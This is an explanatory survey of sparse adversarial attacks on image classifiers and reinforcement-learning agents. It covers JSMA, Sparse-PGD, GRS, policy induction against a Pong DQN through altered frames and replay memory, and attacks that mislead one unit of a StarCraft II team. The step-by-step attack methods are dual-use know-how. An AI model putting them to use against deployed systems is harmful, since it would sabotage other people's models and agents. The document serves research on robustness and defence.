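The attack has two versions. One updates the colours of only the chosen pixels, while the other also updates the rest, so that a newly chosen pixel already has a useful colour. Neither is always better, so Zhong and Liu run both. They then add Sparse-RS, a black-box attack that swaps randomly chosen pixels, gives them random extreme colours, and keeps a swap only if it brings the network closer to a mistake. They call the combination sparse-AutoAttack and count an image as broken if any of the three attacks succeeds.

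On CIFAR-10, with at most 20 of 1,024 pixels changed, the combination reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 93.9% to 0.0%. Four networks trained against small changes to every pixel kept an accuracy of only 5.3% to 6.7%, while a network trained on Sparse-PGD's adversarial examples kept 61.7%.

Sparse-PGD was less effective than Sparse-RS on that last network. Used alone, its two versions left accuracy at 84.6% and 81.7%, while Sparse-RS, which has no access to derivatives, lowered it to 61.8%. The training had made the derivatives misleading without removing the adversarial examples. JSMA would probably perform poorly on such a network too, because it uses derivatives to choose every feature.

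### A random search guided by derivatives

The newest of these attacks, from November 2026, combines the strengths of Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in a single search. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calls it Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). It starts by giving random colours to as many random pixels as the limit allows. Each of its 10,000 steps then works as follows:

1. Rate every unchanged pixel by how much its derivatives predict it would help, and every changed pixel by how much it seems to be helping now.
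2. Draw some unchanged pixels at random, favouring those with high ratings, and the same number of changed pixels, favouring those that seem to help least.
3. Restore the original colours of the second group. Set each colour value in the first group to 0 or 1, whichever the sign of its derivative favours.
4. Run the network, and keep the swap only if it reduces the correct class's lead over the other classes.

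With a limit of 20 pixels, the first swaps each involve 16 pixels, and later ones only one or two. The attack avoids proposing the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap. Otherwise it would waste many steps on the few pixels with the largest derivatives, which are often the least reliable.

Ratings have a stronger effect on which changed pixels are drawn for removal than on which unchanged pixels are drawn to be changed. An unchanged pixel rated two standard deviations above average is only about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one, while a changed pixel with an equally high rating for removal is 7.4 times as likely. The effects differ because, on large photographs, derivatives were found to predict the effect of removing a change much better than the effect of adding one.

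### Which attack is strongest

The GRS study ran several sparse attacks on the same CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network still classified correctly, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| | Ordinary network, 10 pixels | Trained against L-infinity changes, 20 pixels | Trained against L2 changes, 20 pixels | Trained against sparse changes, 20 pixels |
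|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 36.8 | 49.3 | 58.4 | 83.3 |
| σ-zero | 3.2 | 23.3 | 26.9 | 85.8 |
| Sparse-PGD, better version | 0.2 | 9.4 | 5.8 | 80.5 |
| Sparse-RS | 0.1 | 7.2 | 10.9 | 61.4 |
| sparse-AutoAttack | 0.1 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 61.3 |
| GRS | 0.1 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 58.0 |

GRS was stronger than the three-attack combination on two of these networks and weaker on one. Across 18 main tests, including five on ImageNet, it was stronger than the combination or within one percentage point of it in 17, and significantly stronger in eight. GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while running the combination's three attacks in full took 527 to 699 seconds on the same graphics processor.

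The Sparse-PGD results look reliable because the new runs closely match Zhong and Liu's on the same networks. For example, on the network trained against L2 changes, the better version's result is 5.8% in both studies.

The results for σ-zero conflict. Cinà and colleagues found that it beat Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 comparisons, but in the GRS study it is far behind both on most networks. Part of the reason is probably that σ-zero and the GRS study count changes differently. σ-zero counts each colour value separately, so it gains nothing by placing several changes in the same pixel. The GRS study counts pixels, so changing all three colour values of a pixel counts as one change. The GRS study also gave every attack 10,000 steps, which helps slow searches such as Sparse-RS, whereas Cinà and colleagues gave the derivative-based attacks 1,000 steps and Sparse-RS 2,000.

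σ-zero may therefore still be the better choice for data in which each feature counts separately. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) avoids tying an attack to one unit. It also uses a smooth version of the L0 distance, but the attacker can apply it to single features, whole pixels or larger groups.

None of these comparisons includes JSMA. The most similar attack in the table is GreedyPixel, which also adds pixels one at a time in an order based on derivatives. With ten pixels, GreedyPixel left 36.8% of the ordinary network's test images correctly classified, while GRS left 0.1%. JSMA should do better than GreedyPixel because it recomputes the derivatives after every change, whereas GreedyPixel sets its order once, from the original image. But the gap between GreedyPixel and GRS is so large that JSMA is unlikely to come close to GRS.

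### Where JSMA is still used

Recent studies of image attacks mention JSMA mainly as background. *SegPAR* (2026), a paper on attacking networks that label every part of an image, lists JSMA among the early methods. Combey and colleagues noted in 2020 that the attack had spread to cybersecurity, including anomaly and intrusion detection, and researchers still use it there.

JSMA suits such data because the inputs are often small enough that its quadratic cost hardly matters, and because many features are yes-or-no values. With a step of 1, JSMA switches such a feature from 0 to 1, while σ-zero and Sparse-PGD can produce values in between, such as 0.4 for whether a program requests a permission. GRS sets the features it changes to 0 or 1, so it could probably handle yes-or-no features too, but its developers tested it only on images.

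A record altered in only a few places may still be invalid, however. The rules that Sheatsley and colleagues enforced on traffic records exclude impossible combinations, but not traffic that would no longer work as an attack. Success rates on security data therefore measure how often the classifier mislabels a record, which may be more often than a real intruder would get through.

The newer image attacks don't solve this problem either. They let every pixel take any value, so they would need extra rules to make their sparser changes valid in a traffic record or a program file.

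## Applying the score to action values, and steering an agent while it learns

To use JSMA against a DQN, an attacker computes the saliency score from the action values instead of logits. The score is less suited to action values because many features raise or lower all of them together. Even so, Behzadan and Munir used JSMA in January 2017 to make a Pong agent keep losing while it trained.

### What the sign conditions reject

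For a target action t, α is now the derivative of t's action value with respect to a feature, and β is the sum of the derivatives of the other action values. As before, the attacker increases a feature only if α is positive and β is negative.

An action value depends on the situation as well as on the action, so it has two parts:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

V(s) is the value of the best action in state s. The advantage, A(s, a), is zero for the best action and negative for the others. If the ball in Pong is about to pass the opponent's paddle, V is high and all the actions have high values, but the agent's choice still depends only on the advantages.

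A feature that makes the whole situation look better raises V, which raises every action value. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found this pattern in an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. In their plots of the derivatives of its action values, a single feature often had similar derivatives for all the actions. The agent's own health, which affects future reward whatever the agent does next, had the largest derivatives.

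Logits can share a common term too, but training a classifier leaves it arbitrary. Training a DQN fixes the common term, because the action values have to match the reward that follows. The term is often large compared with the advantages. In Pong, for example, the actions tend to have similar values because a single paddle movement rarely decides a point, and the agent can usually correct it a moment later.

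The conditions tolerate only a small common effect. Let m be the average of a feature's derivatives over all n actions, and let e be the amount by which the target's derivative exceeds that average. Then α = m + e and β = (n − 1)m − e, so the feature passes only if:

−e < m < e / (n − 1)

A positive common effect can be at most half of e with three actions, and at most one seventeenth of e with the 18 actions of some Atari games.

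### A three-action example

Here are two features of an agent with three actions:

| | Target action | Second action | Third action | α | β | Score for increasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Feature B | −1.5 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −4.1 | 0 |
| A and B together | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.20 |

Increasing either feature helps the attacker. Increasing feature A raises the target action's value by 0.1 more than the second action's and 0.2 more than the third's. Increasing feature B lowers all three values, but the target's falls by 0.6 less than the second action's and 0.5 less than the third's. JSMA still gives both increases a score of zero, because β is positive for A and α is negative for B. Decreasing either feature also scores zero.

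The pair passes because the general rise in action values from A almost exactly cancels the general fall from B. Together, they raise the target action's value by 0.7 relative to each of the other actions.

Most of that gain comes from B. If the second action leads the target by 0.4 and the third leads it by 0.3, then by the linear estimate, increasing B alone by 1 would put the target ahead, but JSMA changes both features. It also selects B only if a suitable partner exists. If the derivatives of A were 4.0, 3.9 and 3.8, changing the pair would have the same effect on the agent's choice, but β would be 3.6 and JSMA would reject the pair.

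A simple fix is to rank features by the derivative of the target action's value minus the derivative of the currently best action's value, which cancels the common effect. Passing the action values through a softmax, as Huang and colleagues did for FGSM, also removes this effect. If the three actions have equal probabilities, the derivative of the target's probability is 0.03 for A and 0.12 for B, so JSMA on probabilities accepts both and chooses B first. Lin and colleagues kept the raw action values and scored pairs of features in both directions.

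### Networks with memory

A DQN detects motion from a stack of frames, but other agents use a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The original forward derivative required a network without loops. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) removed this restriction in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*.

In a simple recurrent network, the state h at step t depends on the previous state and the current input x:

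h(t) = φ( w · h(t − 1) + w_in · x(t) + b )

To compute the Jacobian, the attacker unfolds the network, replacing the loop with one copy of the layer for each time step. Every copy has the same weights and receives the state from the copy before it. With the loop gone, the chain rule applies as usual. Each entry of the Jacobian links an input at one step to an output at the same or a later step. If w is 0.5 and the slope of φ is 0.8, each step of delay multiplies the derivative by 0.4, so an input from three steps earlier has about 6% of the effect of a current one.

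Papernot and colleagues tested the method on a recurrent network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The network represents each word by 128 numbers, but an attacker can't set these freely because only about 10,000 combinations correspond to words in its dictionary. The attack therefore replaces a word in the review with the dictionary word whose difference from it is closest to the direction given by the signs of the Jacobian, and repeats this until the label changes. In one review, changing "I wouldn't rent this one" to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one" was enough to change the label.

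The attack succeeded on all 2,000 reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. These were all training reviews, which the network had classified with 100% accuracy, while its accuracy on new reviews was 78.21%. The published algorithm doesn't rank words by influence before choosing one to change, so a better search might need fewer changes. The researchers left grammar to future work, and a reader would easily notice the edit in their example.

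An attacker has the whole review from the start, but an agent's future observations depend on actions it hasn't taken yet. To estimate how a changed pixel will affect an action ten steps later, the attacker has to predict the inputs in between. A change can still have a lasting effect through the agent's memory. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, includes attacks on every nth frame to test whether the recurrent state amplifies occasional errors.

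### Continuous actions

Some agents output numbers, such as the force to apply at each joint of a robot, instead of choosing from a list. The attack then has no highest output to aim for and no rival actions from which to form β. In 2015, Papernot and colleagues suggested that for more complex outputs, the attacker could set a target and accept any result within a certain distance of it. In their 2016 work on sequences, they applied this idea to a small recurrent network with real-valued outputs, changing inputs that had a large derivative for the output they wanted to alter and small derivatives for the rest. They showed one successful example but gave no success rate.

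For a policy μ with several outputs and a target action a*, a natural measure is the squared distance D:

D = Σ (μₖ − a*ₖ)², with derivative ∂D/∂xᵢ = 2 Σ (μₖ − a*ₖ) · ∂μₖ/∂xᵢ

Suppose a robot's outputs are 0.5 and 0.1, and the attacker wants −0.5 and 0.1. If a feature's derivatives for the two outputs are 2 and 0, the derivative of D is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4, so the attacker should decrease the feature. A second feature, with derivatives of 2 and 3, also gets 4, although changing it would move the second output away from its target. The second output starts exactly at its target, so its derivative adds nothing to the total. The rule from the 2016 work would correctly rank the first feature higher.

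*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses the squared distance in a variant of FGSM against a simulated running robot. The attack's target is a random action close to the one the agent was going to take.

Other attacks use a critic, a network that estimates the value of an action in a state and that many continuous-control agents train alongside the policy. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) changes the observation in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate. The derivative of that estimate has two parts:

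∂Q(s, π(s))/∂s = (direct effect of s on Q) + (effect of s through the action π(s))

The direct effect measures how much worse the situation looks, and the other part measures how much worse the chosen action becomes. The true state stays the same, so the attack can harm the agent only by changing its action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) criticises the attack because an observation can look terrible and still lead the agent to an action that works well in the true state. The common effect in a DQN raises the same problem, since a feature can change the value of the situation without changing the agent's choice.

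*Reward-Preserving Attacks* avoids the problem by holding the critic's copy of the observation fixed, so the derivative includes only the observation's effect through the action. A sparse attack could use this derivative to rank features, but the attacks on continuous actions described here don't limit how many features they change.

### A policy with the opposite goal

Behzadan and Munir wanted an agent in training to learn a policy chosen by the attacker. They call this policy induction.

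Their attack uses two parts of DQN training. The agent stores each step (an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation) in a replay memory and trains on random batches from it. It also keeps an older copy of its network, the target network, to estimate the value of the next observation. The agent refreshes this copy only at intervals so that the values it trains toward don't shift after every update.

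The attacker can't change the victim's network, its training method or the score, but can alter any pixel before the victim receives the frame. The attacker knows the input format, the reward function and roughly how often the victim refreshes its target network. The 2017 paper does not assume that the attacker knows the exact network design, but Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our Pi Stars*, a survey of attacks on such agents, described the attacker as knowing it.

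Before the victim starts training, the attacker makes two preparations:

1. Train a separate DQN on the same game with the rewards reversed, so that it learns to lose.
2. Create a replica of the victim's network with random weights.

The attacker could instead pick the action the victim values least. But that value holds only if the agent plays as well as possible afterwards, and the attacker plans to interfere at every later step. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) argues more generally that querying a victim does not reveal which actions serve someone else's goal. Its attacker also trains a second agent, but that agent alters the victim's actions instead of its observations.

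Once the victim starts playing, the attacker repeats these steps:

1. Record the victim's last observation, action and reward, and intercept the new frames.
2. Ask the losing policy which action it would take now.
3. Use JSMA to change pixels until the replica gives that action the highest value.
4. Train the replica on this step, using the altered frames.
5. Pass the altered frames to the victim.

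The altered frames can harm the victim in two ways. If the changes transfer from the replica to the victim, the victim takes a losing action. The frames also enter the replay memory, so the victim learns from false observations. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (November 2026) describes a training method that separates these two effects. The agent acts on attacked observations, but its learning targets come from the true states, which a simulator can provide during training.

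Training also counteracts the attack, because the attack doesn't change the rewards. If the victim moves its paddle away from the ball and loses the point, it learns that the move was bad for frames like the ones it saw. The attacker then needs different pixel changes to produce the same action, which is probably why the replica has to keep learning alongside the victim.

### The Pong experiments

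The victim could move up, move down or stand still in a version of Pong that Behzadan and Munir built, playing against a simple computer-controlled opponent. Its input was four stacked frames of 80 by 80 pixels, or 25,600 features. Without an attack, it won 51% of the time after about 1.5 million training steps, which took 16 hours. After two weeks of training, it won more than 80% of the time.

The researchers first tested whether a DQN is vulnerable. They saved the victim's target network at regular intervals during training and took 100 random observations from its replay memory. For each observation, they tried to change the network's top-ranked action to a different, randomly chosen one. JSMA succeeded every time at every stage of training. FGSM's success rate, with a fixed limit on the change to each observation, fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 observations of training.

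To test transfer, they trained another network of similar design on the same replay memory. More than 70% of the altered observations from either method also affected this network.

In the main experiment, the attacker used JSMA on the replica at every observation while the victim trained. The victim's reward quickly fell below that of an agent trained without interference, and the victim kept losing until the experiment ended. In their 2018 survey, Behzadan and Munir add that the victim learned an always-losing policy in almost as many training steps as a normal agent needs to reach its best performance.

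### How strong the evidence is

The 100% success rate comes from an easy test. The attacker had full access to the network and needed to reach one of only two other actions, whereas an attack on a handwritten digit has nine possible targets. Behzadan and Munir limited the size of the changes, but they didn't report the limit, how they measured size, or how many pixels JSMA changed. A perfect success rate means little without the pixel count, because JSMA also never failed in the small MNIST test when the changes had no limit.

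The comparison with FGSM has the same weakness, since FGSM had a fixed limit and JSMA may have made more and more changes during training. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018) gives some idea of how FGSM performs against better-trained Pong agents. Its attacker also has a separate policy that selects the desired action, but the victims have finished training. The average success rate was 86% to 95% on five agents trained for 80 million frames, and 49% to 61% on three agents trained for 200 million. The longer training may have made the agents harder to steer, as in the 2017 results, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

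The transfer test also favoured the attacker, because both networks had a similar design and learned from the same data. "Affected" may mean only that the action changed, not that it became the one the attacker wanted. Still, an attack on an agent doesn't have to succeed at every step. If seven out of ten moves take the paddle away from the ball and three take it back, the paddle ends up four moves further away.

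In the main experiment, the researchers reported only the reward. It shows that the attack stopped the victim from winning, but not that the victim learned the attacker's policy, because an agent that learns nothing also loses at Pong. They could have tested whether it learned the policy by measuring how often its actions matched the losing policy, or by choosing a goal that an untrained agent would not reach by accident, such as keeping the paddle at the top of the screen.

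This experiment also lacked a comparison with random pixel changes. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) partly fills this gap with a different Pong agent. Random noise had to be orders of magnitude larger than FGSM's changes to do similar damage to that agent. The harm in the first experiment therefore probably didn't come from noise alone, but it is unclear whether the attacker's policy contributed anything.

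The victim was also a weak Pong player, winning only 51% of its games against a simple opponent. The result comes from one simplified game.

A further limitation is that an attacker with this much control over the observations could use a simpler attack. Someone who can rewrite every pixel of every frame could draw the ball in the wrong place. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes an attack that needs no derivatives or replica. The attacker randomly swaps the states the victim perceives, so the victim learns a false picture of how its environment works.

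Real attackers usually have less control. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) studies a mobile robot that combines a camera with other sensors, such as a laser rangefinder. The attacker can add a visual trigger to a small share of the training images but cannot tamper with the other sensors. Behzadan and Munir suggested that an attacker in the physical world could move objects or use a laser pointer, but tested neither.

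JSMA would also have to be fast enough to alter each frame before the victim acts. A full pair search over 25,600 features scores about 328 million pairs in its first iteration, more than 1,000 times as many as for an MNIST digit. The paper doesn't report running times or whether the program used the pair search.

### Recovery from intermittent attacks

If true rewards work against the attack, a victim that sometimes receives unaltered frames may be able to recover. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, tested this with DQN agents playing Pong and Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball. They altered each observation with a fixed probability p. Unlike the earlier attack, theirs used FGSM with full access to the victim's network, aimed to cause any wrong action, and began when the agent was already playing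 close to its best.

When p was 0.2 or 0.4, the agents' returns fell steadily to a low point and then recovered. When p was 0.8 or 1, they did not recover before the experiment ended. The researchers suggest that recovery starts once the replay memory holds enough altered observations for the training batches to represent them properly.

The recovered agents played almost as well as the originals on unaltered frames, and better than the originals when the researchers altered every frame after training. The agents attacked at 0.8 or 1 played badly even on unaltered frames, so the attack had damaged the policy itself. This attack had no losing policy to guide it, so the result supports the suspicion that the victim in the first experiment could have kept losing without learning the attacker's policy.

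Behzadan and Hsu (2019) tried to derive the threshold in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*. They treat the average training error for each state as a mixture of errors from normal and altered experiences. They argue that the bias from the altered experiences shrinks only if the agent becomes increasingly likely to draw normal ones from its memory. They conclude that p must be below 0.5 if the attacker aims for any wrong action and the agent samples its memory uniformly.

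This last step is doubtful. When an attack begins, the share of normal experiences in the memory falls from 100% towards 1 − p for every value of p above zero, including those at which agents recovered. A simple majority of normal experiences may well be what matters, but the condition in the derivation doesn't establish it.

Behzadan and Hsu also attacked a DQN that balances a pole on a moving cart, a task with four features. The agent recovered quickly at attack rates of 0.2 and 0.4 but not at 0.8 or 1. At the higher rates, its performance held briefly, then collapsed about 50,000 steps after the attack began, when altered experiences had replaced the last normal ones in its memory. The results from all three tasks are therefore consistent with a threshold of 0.5, but also with any other value between 0.4 and 0.8.

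An attack on rewards had a similar outcome. The 2018 survey describes an experiment in which an attacker reversed the sign of up to 5% of the rewards in each training batch for an agent that defends a computer network. The agent learned more slowly but still found the best actions.

### Noisy networks

In their first paper, Behzadan and Munir pointed out that the attack works best once the victim has mostly stopped taking random actions, because the attacker can't influence those. A new DQN acts almost entirely at random to explore, then takes fewer random actions as it learns. Behzadan and Munir suggested that an agent could go back to taking more random actions when its performance drops.

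They later tested a different kind of randomness, using a noisy network, which adds random noise to its weights and learns how much noise each weight should have. The noise makes the agent try different actions, so it doesn't need to choose some at random. The noise might also make the agent harder to attack through a replica, because the weights of the two networks keep changing in different ways.

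In *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) repeated the replica-based training attack on agents playing three Atari games. They used FGSM instead of JSMA, changed each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255, and started the attack when the agents' action values were beginning to converge. Ordinary DQN agents got worse in all three games. Agents trained with parameter-space noise declined much less, and in Assault the attack had almost no effect on them.

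The noisy agents were also less vulnerable after training, especially to attacks built using a replica. The researchers think the noise reduces transfer, although they did not measure transfer separately.

These results partly conflict with the December 2017 experiments, in which agents with noisy networks lost more of their return before recovering but started to recover sooner. When the researchers altered every frame after training, the noisy agents did worse than the ordinary ones in every case. Most of those agents had already been attacked during training, and the games were different, which may explain the difference in results. The attacker also had full access to the victim's network, so any reduction in transfer would not have protected the agents.

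## Misleading one member of a cooperative team

An attacker facing a team of agents can limit the number of agents misled as well as the number of features changed. Lin and colleagues tested this in 2020 with a version of JSMA on one member of a five-unit team in StarCraft II. The team normally won almost every battle but lost all of them when the attacker altered what that unit observed. However, much of the damage occurred because the team depended heavily on each of its members.

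### The team and its victim

The battles take place on 2s3z, a small map from a standard set of StarCraft II tests. The team has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. It faces an identical squad controlled by the game's built-in AI. A separate agent controls each allied unit and sees only what is near that unit. Each agent has 11 actions: moving in one of four directions, stopping, attacking one of the five enemies, and a "do nothing" action reserved for dead units.

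*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) lists 80 numbers in each agent's observation on this map. Each of the five enemies and four allies has eight, such as distance, health and unit type, and the remaining eight describe the agent's own condition and movement. Lin and colleagues count 96. The extra 16 are probably the agent's previous action (11 yes-or-no values) and its identity within the team (five), which the standard training program for these tests also feeds to the network.

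The team learned with QMIX, a training method for cooperative agents. Each agent has its own network, which estimates action values from what that agent has observed. During training, another network combines the values of the five chosen actions into one value for the team. QMIX doesn't allow negative weights in this second network, so a higher value for one agent's action never lowers the team's value. Each agent can therefore take its own highest-valued action. After training, the agents no longer need the combining network, so the attack involves only the victim's network, which has 96 inputs and 11 outputs.

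### Finding the most harmful action

In Pong, an attacker can train a separate agent to lose and then copy its moves. In a team battle, it is harder to tell which action by one unit would hurt the team most, because that depends on how the other four respond. The game also provides no derivatives of the team's reward with respect to the victim's observation, so the attacker can't directly compute how changing the observation would affect the reward.

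Lin and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train an attacker's policy that picks the victim's actions while its teammates play as usual. The attacker's reward rises as the team's reward falls, so the policy learns which actions do the most harm over the whole battle. The attacker then alters the victim's observation so that the victim chooses the action the policy picked.

The attacker may rarely be able to make the victim take the most harmful action. Suppose action A would reduce the team's reward by 5 points but the attacker can induce it only 20% of the time, while action B would reduce the reward by 3 points and the attacker can induce it 80% of the time. On average, aiming for A reduces the reward by 1 point and aiming for B reduces it by 2.4. Lin and colleagues therefore included an optional penalty that steers the attacker's policy away from actions that are hard to induce.

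### d-JSMA

The second step uses d-JSMA, a version of JSMA with a variable step size. For each pair of features, the attacker computes α and β from the action values as before, but a single score covers both directions:

S = −α × β if α and β have opposite signs; otherwise S = 0

The attacker picks the pair with the highest score and changes both features by θ × sign(α). If α is 2 and β is −3, the pair scores 6 and both features increase. If α is −2 and β is 3, the score is also 6, but both features decrease. Under the linear estimate, both changes raise the target's value by 2θ and lower the others by a total of 3θ.

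Scoring pairs helps when action values rise and fall together, but it can also hide useful features. Suppose one feature has an α of 3 and a β of −2, and another has an α of −3 and a β of 2. Increasing the first or decreasing the second would help the attacker, but the pair scores zero because the two α values sum to zero, as do the two β values.

If the attack fails to produce the target action, the attacker increases θ and tries again. The attacker therefore makes large changes only to observations that are difficult to attack.

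With 96 features, JSMA has only 4,560 pairs to score, about 72,000 times fewer than for the four stacked frames of the Pong agent. The computation that rules it out on large photographs is therefore negligible here. The small input is a disadvantage for FGSM, however, because FGSM relies on tiny changes adding up across many features. If the average weight were the same, FGSM would need a step 294 times as large on 96 features as on the 28,224 of a standard Atari input to have the same effect.

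### From 20 points to 9.4

The attack reduced the team's average reward from 20 to about 9.4 and its win rate to 0%. Lin and colleagues give two figures for the win rate without an attack, 98.9% and 99.8%, but the difference is too small to affect the result.

Most of the available reward comes from damage and kills, so a reward of 9.4 doesn't mean that the team was half as likely to win. The game awards points for damage, 10 points for each enemy killed and 200 for victory, then scales the total so that the maximum is 20. The two enemy Stalkers have 160 points of health and shield each and the three Zealots have 150 each, so the maximum before scaling is about 770 for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for victory, or 1,020 in total. Victory is worth only about 3.9 of the 20 points, and a losing team can score almost 16. The attacked team still earned nearly 60% of the points available for damage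 and kills.

On average, d-JSMA changed the observation by an L1 distance of 8.33, compared with 20.37 for an iterative version of FGSM. It needed less total change, but it did not necessarily change only a few features, because an L1 distance of 8.33 could mean about eight features changed by 1 each or 83 changed by 0.1. It is also a large change for an input of 96 features, most of which range from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1.

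Lin and colleagues also tried a fixed θ of 0.1. The team then won between 2% and 83% of its battles, depending on how the attacker chose the target action. With steps this small, the choice of target can decide whether the attack makes the team lose almost every battle or mostly fails. A penalty for hard-to-induce actions should help most in this situation.

### How much damage comes from losing a teammate

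When Lin and colleagues forced the victim to take random actions, without using adversarial examples, the team won only 3.4% of its battles. Learning which actions to induce could therefore lower the win rate by at most another 3.4 percentage points. Adversarial examples still matter because they let an attacker who can't control the victim's actions cause this damage by altering what the victim observes. But any method that kept the victim from contributing to the team would have caused most of the fall in the win rate.

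Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence more directly in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They disabled one randomly chosen unit and left the other units' observations unaltered. An ordinary QMIX team then won 0% of its battles on 2s3z, the same as under Lin and colleagues' attack.

The ordinary team probably lost largely because its members had learned to fight only as a group of five. Four units can usually beat five on this map if they have learned to adapt. A team that Lee and colleagues had trained to cope with disrupted cooperation won 81.7% of its battles with one unit missing.

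The team can tolerate brief disruption much better than sustained disruption. The 2025 Wolfpack study replaced actions with random ones at only eight steps of a battle, and an ordinary QMIX team still won 80.4% of the time on 2s3z. Making one member act randomly throughout the battle, or misleading the same member at every step, is a much harsher test.

Changes to observations also do less damage when the attacker keeps switching victims. In the 2026 study, an FGSM attack picked a random agent at each step and changed each of its 80 observed features by up to 0.1. The L1 distance was therefore at most 8, close to the 8.33 for d-JSMA, yet the team won 58.3% of its battles. The attack also aimed only to lower the value of the victim's chosen action and didn't choose a harmful replacement, so the comparison doesn't show how much better JSMA selects features.

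### What the attacker has to control

Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the victim's weights and can rewrite its observations. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) argues that both assumptions may be impractical in the real world. The attacker also needs many practice battles against the team to learn which actions to induce.

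The attack also treats every feature as a continuous number. A unit is either a Stalker or a Zealot, but d-JSMA can turn a type value of 0 into 0.1. If the 96 inputs include the agent's identity and previous action, the attacker can alter those in the same way, although no real battle would produce such values.

Some features also depend on one another. An enemy 0.3 across and 0.4 up from the agent is at a distance of 0.5. If the attacker raises the horizontal value to 0.6 but leaves the distance at 0.5, the observation describes an impossible position, since the distance should be about 0.72. The results therefore show how the network responds to altered numbers, not what an attacker could achieve by moving objects in the game or interfering with a real sensor.

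### One victim in a larger team

A larger team should depend less on each member. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, tested Lin and colleagues' attack on four maps with more units. They compared it with Adversarial Minority Influence, the attack from the 2023 paper, which controls one fixed agent's actions directly, and with their own attack, AdapAM, which chooses a new victim at every step. The table gives the win rates of ordinary QMIX teams:

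| Map | Allied units | No attack | Lin and colleagues, fixed victim | Direct control, fixed victim | AdapAM, changing victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 8 | 100% | 32% | 25% | 0% |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 100% | 25% | 17% | 0% |
| bane_vs_bane | 24 | 100% | 43% | 36% | 22% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 94% | 47% | 39% | 28% |

Lin and colleagues' attack never reduced the win rate to zero on these maps. Better adversarial examples would probably not have helped much, because even directly controlling the fixed victim lowered the win rate by only another seven or eight percentage points. Changing the victim during the battle made a much larger difference.

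Surprisingly, one misled unit out of 27 can halve a team's win rate. A unit that takes harmful actions may do more damage than a missing one. On 1c3s5z, the ordinary team in Lee and colleagues' 2026 study won 80.8% of its battles with a random unit disabled, far more than the 25% under Lin and colleagues' attack. But on 8m, it won only 13.3% with a unit disabled, less than the 32% under the attack. A misled unit can still draw enemy fire, which may matter more on 8m. The two studies also trained different teams, and Chen and colleagues' fixed victim on 1c3s5z may have been an especially important unit.

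AdapAM also does not need the victim's weights. The attacker records what the agents observe and do, trains substitute networks to imitate them, and makes adversarial examples on the substitutes with a Carlini-Wagner attack. These examples then have to transfer to the real agents. The attacker needs less access than Lin and colleagues assumed, but still a lot, because the policy that chooses the victim takes the state of the whole battle as input and the attacker has to control the victims' actions while training it.

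AdapAM's changes were also smaller. On 1c3s5z, the L-infinity distance was 0.14, compared with 0.19 for Lin and colleagues' attack. AdapAM limits the Euclidean size of the change, not the number of altered features, so it is sparse only in that it misleads one agent at a time.

In the largest teams, AdapAM, which targets one agent, reduced the win rate less than random changes to every agent's observations did. The random changes lowered it to 16% on bane_vs_bane and 23% on 27m_vs_30m. However, they were about twice as large as AdapAM's changes, with L-infinity distances of 0.37 and 0.39, and a program that watches for unusual actions could detect them much more easily.

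### Choosing agents and moments

Most later attacks on teams limit the number of agents or time steps attacked, not the number of features changed. Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Sparse Adversarial Attack in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, limited both agents and time steps. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022) introduced a way to choose the most vulnerable agents when the attacker can mislead only a fixed number of them.

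Choosing which agents to mislead resembles JSMA's choice of features. Two agents that look unimportant on their own may replace each other, so the team fails only if the attacker misleads both. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the search for the most vulnerable group as NP-hard, like the search for the smallest set of pixels. Its method, which uses greedy search and reinforcement learning, found groups whose failure severely damaged large teams.

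The Wolfpack attack chooses both agents and moments, but it replaces the agents' actions directly instead of altering their observations. It works in waves of four steps:

1. Pick a moment when a predictive model expects the attack to reduce the team's value most.
2. Make one randomly chosen agent take the action with the lowest value for the team.
3. Estimate which other agents would change their behaviour most in response, for example to protect the first victim.
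4. Make those agents take harmful actions for the next three steps.

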